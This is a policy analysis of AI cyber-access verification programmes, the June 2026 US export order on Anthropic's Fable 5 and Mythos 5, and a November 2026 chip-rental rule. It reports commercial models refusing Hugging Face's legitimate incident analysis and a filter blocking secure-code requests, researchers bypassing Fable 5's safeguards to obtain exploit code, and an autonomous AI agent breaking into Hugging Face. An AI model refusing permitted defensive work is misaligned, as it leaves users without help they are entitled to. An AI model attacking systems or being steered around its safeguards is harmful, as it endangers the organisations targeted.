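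Anthropic also takes applications for its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens Claude's refusals for approved professionals much as Daybreak Blue does. Glasswing differs from Daybreak in that Anthropic decides whom to approach.

The two programmes' sizes can't be compared directly, because Daybreak's is given in professionals and Glasswing's in organisations. One bank in Glasswing could have a hundred people using Mythos. But Daybreak is open to people OpenAI has never heard of. WWT says some applicants to the two application programmes report approval within a business day, although OpenAI doesn't promise a time. Glasswing took about two months to grow from its first partners to hundreds.

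There is still a good argument for limiting access to chosen partners. If the maker of a browser or an operating system finds and fixes its own security holes first, Lena's clients are safer even though neither they nor Lena used the model. A small group is also easier to monitor. Limiting access works best for a short period, before similar models become common, and for software that has a well-staffed owner. It helps less for a small shop with a neglected website, which needs someone like Lena to check it.

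RUSI accepts that vetting experts before giving them stronger models can be reasonable, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what someone who doesn't qualify can do about it. Its objection applies to both companies' designs. OpenAI publishes its steps and some of the factors it considers, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but not how it weighs them. A self-taught tester with six clients probably can't show that they strengthen the ecosystem, which Cisco can easily do. Outsiders know even less about how Glasswing participants are chosen, because the decision begins with Anthropic's own view of who matters.

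Both programmes also favour rich countries. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), posted in April, names 17 organisations that had signed up. All 17 have their headquarters in the United States, and eight are banks or asset managers. Daybreak is not available in every region, which OpenAI attributes to its identity-verification and eligibility requirements. Testers who live in an excluded region can't get access, even with a good record.

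Money is a smaller obstacle. A paid plan and a hardware key cost much more, relative to income, in Kampala than in Chicago. But OpenAI has offered credits to defenders, $10 million in February and later $1 billion, according to its *Daybreak* page. The credits pay for use of the models, but they don't help an applicant whose region or identity document OpenAI won't accept.

### What an identity check establishes

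An identity check connects an account to a person. This makes bans more effective, because a banned user needs somebody else's documents to return, not just a new email address. It also lets the police match the account's logs to a name, so people who expect to commit a crime have good reason not to apply with their own passports.

An identity check can't establish what a user intends. Someone with a clean record may be planning a first offence, and an honest employee may later develop a grudge, so OpenAI still has to monitor what verified users do.

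Even the link between account and person holds only while the verified person is using the account. Biometric Update distinguishes Persona's check, which connects a real person to the account at the start, from the hardware key, which protects the account at each later login. The key works well against phishing, in which a fake website tricks a user into typing a password, but offers little protection against a willing seller, who can hand over the key with the account. A member may also register two keys, keep one and mail the other to the buyer.

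OpenAI forbids members to resell access or pass other people's requests through their accounts. But resellers already break similar terms for ordinary models, and an account that can be used to write exploits should fetch a higher price. The seller runs a greater risk than an ordinary reseller, because OpenAI has the seller's real name. Giving honest members this reason not to lend their accounts may be the most useful thing the identity check does.

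The identity check also matters only as long as the filters on ordinary accounts work, because an attacker who can get past them doesn't need to apply for access. In April, OpenAI provided GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and to its American counterpart for evaluation of the model's cyber abilities and safeguards.

### Documents, errors and appeals

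Applicants give up some privacy to get access. Lena has to trust OpenAI with her work and Persona with her identity document. A leak of passport scans would be worse than usual if it also revealed who had applied for Daybreak. Criminals and intelligence services would both like a list of the real names of people whose accounts can write exploits.

According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, the company removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts after a technical fault in the verification process. OpenAI called it "our error" and apologised, but the people affected had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of getting their access back. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected.

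OpenAI's system may offer another attempt to an applicant who fails the identity check. If it doesn't, support staff can't overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Someone who was refused because their name resembles a fraudster's, or because their identity card photographed badly, may never learn the reason. Approved members have somewhat more recourse when a prompt is refused, because support staff take their complaints about particular blocked requests.

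People who never apply can be wrongly refused in a different way. When a request to Anthropic's Fable triggers its cyber filter, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, told TechCrunch that just asking for secure code caused this switch, and he suspected that the filter reacted to keywords.

### Proving one attribute without giving a name

Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy. Suppose a professional body examines Lena's work and issues a digitally signed credential to her phone. The credential includes her name, her country and the fact that she is a qualified tester. When she applies to OpenAI, her phone discloses only that she is qualified. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets OpenAI confirm the signature is genuine without learning who she is or anything else in the credential.

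Daybreak already uses a similar but simpler idea for the hardware key. When Lena registers her key, it sends signed information about its model, so OpenAI can confirm that it is a certified product. The signature doesn't identify the key's owner.

A credential that reveals only the user's qualification would make bans almost useless. If OpenAI closed Lena's account, she could apply again the next day with the same credential, and OpenAI wouldn't recognize her. The usual remedy is for the credential to generate a different fixed pseudonym for each service. OpenAI would always see the same pseudonym for Lena, so a ban would hold. Anthropic would see a different one, so the two companies couldn't combine their records or warn each other about her.

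The ability to prosecute is harder to preserve. Lena's credential could carry her name in encrypted form, with a key that the professional body uses only under a court order. Her anonymity would then depend on that body's honesty and security, and an investigator in another country might wait a long time for its cooperation. Anonymity would also make it safer to lend access to someone else, since OpenAI would no longer know whom to blame, and the check would lose much of the deterrent that makes it worthwhile now.

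Somebody also has to issue the credential. This is fairly easy for age checks, because governments already hold dates of birth. Security testers have no universal register, and many good ones have no formal qualification. A programme that accepted only certificates from recognised bodies could exclude the same independent researchers who struggle with Daybreak now.

### Where blocked defenders went

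The best-documented case of defenders switching models comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, which the providers' filters blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder.

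Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own machines. It says AI analysis let its staff do in hours what would usually take days. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that the attackers turned out to be OpenAI's agents, and names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that had refused to help Hugging Face.

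This is clearly substitution, but filters on commercial models caused it, not an identity check. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no application to Daybreak or to Anthropic's programme. Approval might well have prevented the problem, since Blue is meant for incident response and malware analysis. WWT advises every company that defends software to get a verified account before it needs one. Hugging Face instead recommends having a capable model ready on one's own machines, though it adds that its experience is no argument against safety measures on commercial models.

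There is much less evidence about people who applied and were refused, or who got a lower tier than they wanted. The Vanguard USA relays TechCrunch's report that some researchers feel Blue puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, argues that open-weight models have closed most of the reasoning gap that used to make refusals worth tolerating. Both are reasons to switch to open-weight models, and some people probably have. But these are opinions, and neither source has data on how many applicants were refused or where they went.

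Not every defender who switches makes misuse more likely. Losing the provider's logs matters a great deal when the user is an attacker, but Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and published what it had done, so the public lost very little without those logs.

Easier approval also wouldn't bring back all such users. Hugging Face found that running GLM-5.2 itself had the further advantage of keeping the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, on its own systems. Using a Daybreak account, even one approved within a day, would have meant sending that data to OpenAI.

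## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily adopted the checks described so far. The US government imposed a blunter one with its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to shut out all users for more than two weeks. The shutdown is a rare chance to see where people go when a leading model becomes unavailable, but the evidence is weaker than some coverage suggested.

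### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern behind it. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, reports that Anthropic had disabled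 both models for all users by midnight. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government backed down in two steps. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were over 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

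### Why a nationality rule stopped everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign network addresses would have been quick, but a user's location does not reliably indicate nationality.

Anthropic's servers are a very effective chokepoint, which is why it could withdraw both models worldwide in one evening. R Street therefore overstates its case when it argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit or a serial number they can trace. But Anthropic lacked information about who was using the models. R Street is more convincing when it points out that an American could have put a foreigner's question to the model and forwarded the answer, which no passport check would catch.

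The partial release of 26 June avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. Officials can review a list of a hundred or so organisations. But an approved organisation may well employ foreigners too, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

The clause on citizenship data that Anthropic added to its privacy policy could allow a more selective ban next time. HSF Kramer presumes Anthropic added it to comply. Asking for a nationality is much easier than verifying it, so collecting the data may not satisfy a similar order. If it does, foreign users could be worse off. The June shutdown also cut off Americans, which gave many American companies a reason to complain. An order that stopped only foreigners would have fewer opponents in the United States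 and might last longer.

Because Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for everyone, nobody could get around the order by borrowing an American's account. We can therefore learn something from the episode about substitution and drop-out, but nothing about evasion.

### The dispute over the trigger

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

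The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was and how Anthropic responded. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's handling of it. The article also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a similar account. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the administration reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.

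A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be mostly true. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but he could still have been willing to fix it.

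Anthropic has published more on the technical question than the government has. It reports that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, an attacker could have used other models to get the examples in Amazon's report. But the method might achieve more than those examples show, and Anthropic ran the tests itself with a great deal of money at stake. Neither Amazon's report nor the government's evidence is public.

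The outcome of the dispute fits Anthropic's account somewhat better. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and promised closer cooperation. The government then let the model return. If the researchers had unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do, a filter aimed at one technique would be a modest remedy. But Rozenshtein notes that the government had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

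A rule about nationality is also an odd response to a flaw in a model's safeguards, since an American criminal can exploit the flaw as easily as a foreign one. The rule makes more sense if the government mainly feared foreign intelligence services or rival laboratories. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that officials worried about distillation. But that report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

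Hoefer thinks the underlying disagreement is about when a government should control a model. One test is whether the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under that test, Anthropic's results are close to a complete defence if they hold up. A broader test is whether the model has a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Under that one, Anthropic's results don't matter, but nearly every frontier model is a candidate for control. Hoefer takes the broader test seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. He also warns that agencies may drift toward it because it is easier to apply, since they don't need to know what every other model can do. Commerce has not said which test it used.

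Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department also issued no comparable order for GPT-5.5. The government's later request to OpenAI weakens this suspicion a little, but it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

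### The legal basis

The Commerce Department didn't publish its letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review, the department cited two provisions. One is a regulation on military-intelligence use by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

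The regulation fits the order poorly. It concerns certain countries and military-intelligence uses, but Commerce barred Canadians and Danes along with Russians and did not explain which such uses the two models enabled. The section on emerging technology fits better because it isn't tied to particular countries. Neither provision settles whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. Harvard Law Review concludes that if answering a prompt isn't a release of technology, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

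The order's breadth was also new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that earlier "is informed" letters on chips concerned dealings with specific parties. The letter to Anthropic covered nearly everyone who isn't American.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have invoked an exception for software already widely disseminated. The exception seems hard to apply here, because Anthropic has disseminated only the software's answers and never the software itself.

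The government might have used sanctions law instead, since the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Rozenshtein is more generous to the government and finds its authority plausible, though the case for a blanket ban would still depend on whether Anthropic's filters were too weak. A court could have examined that question, but Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing.

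### The Legion lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on top of Anthropic's models. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

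MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of going beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the main sanctions statute allow, as well as the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces the threat of arbitrary disruption. She was speaking for her client, but the case did end without settling whether the order was lawful, so Commerce could rely on the same legal theory again.

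HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get a company better results than litigation. Cooperation was faster here, but a private settlement gives the next developer no ruling to rely on.

### Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release so officials can check for cyber and other security risks. HSF Kramer notes that the executive order expressly creates no mandatory licence or pre-clearance. According to R Street, the president had scrapped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders argued it would slow American developers down.

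HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model before release, and Fox Business's sources say officials had told the company that this launch would be the first test of the executive order. Taking part in the voluntary process didn't protect the company from a compulsory order three days after launch. R Street calls the export order the pre-clearance regime that the president had disclaimed. Commerce withdrew a product already on sale, but a developer planning its next release would still conclude that it in effect needs clearance first.

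On 26 June 2026, with Fable 5 still unavailable, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 first to selected partners approved by the US government, and more widely in the following weeks. The administration had asked for this. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. The restriction was short. Billing data cited by the investor Tunguz suggests that by July ordinary companies were paying for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of OpenAI's main models.

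Access under the GPT-5.6 arrangement depended on whether the government had approved an organisation, so OpenAI did not need to know anybody's nationality. The immediate result for a small company abroad was that it could not use the model, just as under the Anthropic order.

### What governs foreign use now

Now that the June order has been lifted, whether foreigners can use American models again depends mostly on the developers' own policies. Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the bill that would extend export control to remote access had not become law by November. Sanctions still apply to some countries and customers, but no published general rule requires a developer to check a user's nationality or get a licence before answering a prompt from abroad.

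The public may not know about every restriction, because "is informed" letters are confidential. The June order became known within hours because Anthropic announced it. A developer that received a narrower letter, covering a few foreign customers, might not announce it.

Anthropic also remains under informal conditions. Sobhan cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early access for government testers and a share of its computing power for joint research. These commitments concern what the government learns about the models, and none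 of the published ones limits which foreigners may use them.

### Reactions abroad and among customers

Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI, Sobhan reports. R Street expects other governments to conclude that depending on American platforms is a strategic liability. The order also interrupted an allied government's safety work. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web, and could no longer look for the sort of flaw that had prompted the order.

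In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised business customers to find every internal tool that might call either model, including software that switches to the newest model automatically, and to record when they stopped using the models and what they used instead. The firm noted that Claude Opus 4.8 was still available, but warned that even switching to it might require a new review of customer contracts and data rules.

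These reactions give companies and governments a reason to keep a second supplier, but they don't show how many found one.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers, publishes data on each model's traffic. The online article *Quantitative Analysis* used these data to argue that GLM, the model family of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, took much of Anthropic's share during the shutdown. The table gives the article's weekly figures as percentages of prompt tokens. One row combines DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent, and the last row is the remainder.

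| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| Everyone else | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Anthropic's share fell most, by 3.1 percentage points, if measured from the launch week, when many people were presumably trying Fable 5 out of curiosity. Measured from the week before the launch, it fell by 1.5 points, and Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 5.6 trillion because the whole platform was growing. Google, which was under no export order, lost 3.2 points over the same four weeks.

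The zeros for GLM are wrong. The article's own daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or roughly 1.8 percent of the platform's traffic. The later weekly figures roughly match the traffic of the new GLM-5.2 alone, so the article probably left GLM-5.1 out of its weekly table. With both models included, GLM's share still rose substantially, from about 1.8 percent to about 7.2 percent.

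The bigger problem is that Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. A good new model at that price would have attracted users even without the order. The daily figures allow a crude test, because from 13 to 15 June Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had not yet been announced. GLM's traffic on those days was 36 to 50 billion tokens, below its earlier average, and it jumped to 262 billion on the day of the announcement. This timing fits the new release much better than the shutdown, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the shutdown, because two of the three days were a weekend and companies need time to choose a replacement.

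Even on generous assumptions, the shutdown explains only part of GLM's growth. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept its launch-week share, and every token it lost went to GLM, the shutdown would account for about 140 billion of the roughly 270 billion tokens a day that GLM gained.

It is also unclear whether Chinese developers gained as a group. The five in the table, including GLM, had 66.8 percent of traffic before the launch and 65.8 percent at the end of June, which suggests that GLM grew largely at the expense of other Chinese models. This comparison is not fully reliable, though. The listed developers account for 99.8 percent of traffic in the first week and 95.2 percent in the last, and the first figure leaves implausibly little for everyone else on a platform with 446 models. If the unlisted developers are mostly Chinese, the Chinese total may have risen by a few points.

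OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they are largely developers who can change models by editing a line of code, so they probably switch faster than a company with a contract and a compliance department. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own website or a big cloud platform don't appear in the data. Anyone who lost Fable 5 could also go back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell only about 5 percent between the launch week and the last week of June, so many of them may have done that and stayed with an accountable provider.

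### Billing data and the months after

Billing records cover a different group of customers. Ramp, which issues company payment cards, estimates model use from the bills of 70,000 businesses. In figures reproduced by Willison (2026), Fable 5 accounted for 8.0 percent of these businesses' spending on Anthropic's models in July, after its return, compared with 28.0 percent for Opus 4.8. Tunguz, also using Ramp's data, puts Fable 5's share of Anthropic's tokens at 6 percent a month after launch.

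If OpenRouter's users had similar habits, losing Fable 5 would have directly displaced about one percent of the platform's traffic. This is a rough guess, since interest was probably higher in launch week and some customers may have avoided Fable 5 in July because they no longer trusted it to stay available. Still, it suggests that most of Anthropic's business never depended on the model that the government stopped.

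The move toward Chinese models continued after Fable 5 came back. Minevich's *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026) reports that in July Chinese models took all top five places on OpenRouter for the first time, led by Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that their volume on the platform grew sevenfold between March and August. But Chinese models already accounted for about two-thirds of the platform's traffic in the first week of June, before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and later withdrew it.

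Price is the more likely reason. Sacra finds that developers are replacing expensive models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks. According to Tunguz, the six models that accounted for 80 percent of the volume in the week of 10 August cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5. American AI companies evidently think price matters too. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80 percent and Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5.

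The shutdown may have pushed some customers in the same direction, especially those abroad who now worry about another order. Total traffic figures don't distinguish these customers from those looking for lower prices. OpenRouter could better estimate the shutdown's effect by comparing the later choices of accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with those of other Claude users, but it still would not know which accounts belonged to foreign customers.

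## The November 2026 rule on renting chips in foreign data centres

The June order cut people off from two finished models, while the November rule concerns the chips a company needs to build its own. Chinese companies could still rent these chips abroad after the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export law does not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

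Large Chinese developers used the gap. Training abroad increased steadily after the United States tightened restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Alibaba and ByteDance leased capacity in Southeast Asia from non-Chinese operators. DeepSeek had stockpiled enough chips to keep training at home. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

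On 19 November 2026 BIS put an interim final rule into force to close the gap. An interim final rule applies while the public can still comment on it, and comments on this one are open until 19 January 2027.

### Earlier attempts

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run KYC checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. The companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over bans on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer rents and can suspend the customer's access at any time.

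In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized it when the Biden administration left office. The rule would have done little about rentals in Southeast Asia, since a Malaysian company that rents out its own chips is not an American cloud provider.

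The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how many chips could reach foreign data centres. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it required a licence to export advanced chips to any country except 18 allies and partners. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. Industry and some allied governments protested, and BIS announced on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

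BIS had no replacement ready. In interim guidance, it asked chip sellers to look harder at cloud companies when they noticed warning signs. National Law Review wrote at the time that officials were probably worried about reopening the rental gap, and predicted that a later rule would restrict the cloud companies in some way.

The replacement rule took eighteen months. When it was issued, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. It also reports that the Treasury Secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against the company. BIS's press release (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction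 of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

### The threshold in chips

The new section 744.24 covers advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. Anyone sending them to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance".

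The restricted countries are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. (Katten lists 24 embargoed countries and National Law Review counts 22.) A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Lantern, the software group in Hangzhou, therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through its Singapore subsidiary.

Total processing performance (TPP) rates a chip by the speed its manufacturer claims for it. The basic operation in AI computing is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. To get the TPP, take the number of these operations the chip can do per second at its peak, in trillions, double it, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers:

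2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

It takes at least 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. BIS did not publish the threshold in hardware quantities, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* gives approximate figures for several products.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
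| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of frontier AI. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieved 40 percent of that rate, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s.

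The threshold is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, that the Diffusion Rule let a single buyer receive each year without a licence. Unlike that limit on buyers, the new threshold limits what a data centre provides to restricted companies, regardless of who bought the chips or how many the data centre has in total.

The new threshold seems to apply to the combined access of all the restricted companies at a data centre. As WilmerHale reads the interim final rule (IFR), BIS counts the access that "companies within the IFR's scope" receive at the site. If ten Chinese start-ups each rented 80 H100s in the same building, the total of 800 would put the data centre over the limit, and a start-up could lose its access because of what the others rent.

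BIS counts "linked data centers" as one if they share resources and work as a unified whole, even when the link is only digital. An operator therefore can't get under the threshold just by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

The rule makes an exception for recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app or suggests products in an online shop. The chips must do nothing else, the system must not generate new content, and the supplier must file a report with BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's preamble contradicts this by stating that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

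### What an exporter has to find out

Suppose a company in Texas is selling B200 servers to a data centre in Osaka, and Lantern's Singapore subsidiary plans to rent 350 of the chips. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total 12.6 million TPP, so the Texas company needs a licence if it knows about the plan. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

BIS expects the Texas company to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, keep records of it, and be able to hand it over, so the company can't protect itself by not asking. The checks have to establish whether anyone located or headquartered in a restricted country owns or controls any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. According to National Law Review, BIS included control to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. The Texas company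 would therefore want to know about Lantern's Berlin firm too, even though Lantern owns only 49 percent of it.

If the Osaka data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the Texas company knew of a prohibited use, which is more serious than an unresolved red flag. A privacy law that prevents the data centre from naming its customers would presumably have the same effect as a refusal. BIS listed other warning signs in May 2025, including a buyer with almost no online presence and a shipment with no known installation address.

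Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. If a Danish firm rents the Osaka chips and trains a model on them for Lantern, the data centre is serving Lantern indirectly. So the data centre has to ask the Danish firm about its clients, much as a bank may have to ask about a customer's customers.

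Katten recommends that data centres get written statements from customers of what they will use the chips for, forbid resale in the contract, reserve the right to audit, and keep a running total of the computing power they allocate. It also suggests that lenders make similar checks before financing a data centre. A dishonest customer can sign a false statement, but a data centre has few customers of this size, so it can investigate each one.

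### When a customer changes later

If a data centre begins using its chips after delivery to serve restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its own authorisation. This requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even if someone else imported them. A seller that ships without a licence must warn the buyer about it.

A change of ownership can have the same result. Suppose the Danish firm rents 400 B200s in Osaka for its own projects, and Lantern buys the firm halfway through the lease. The firm's ultimate parent is now in Hangzhou, and the chips total 14.4 million TPP (400 × 36,000). The data centre would apparently need a licence to continue the lease, so it has to keep checking who owns its large customers throughout their leases.

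According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold when the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. For direct sales of advanced chips to China, it presumes refusal except for some weaker models, so the new rule is at least formally less strict about granting licences.

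### Licences for particular countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the quantity or who will use them. BIS is concerned that somebody will divert the chips to China after they arrive. It will consider each country's export controls and cooperation with American investigators.

Buyers don't need this licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. Instead, the exporter must send BIS a monthly report. National Law Review says the report must identify the parties, their ultimate parents, the products, the quantities and the destination. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia subject to monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. The American company is still subject to section 744.24 if it rents the chips to Lantern.

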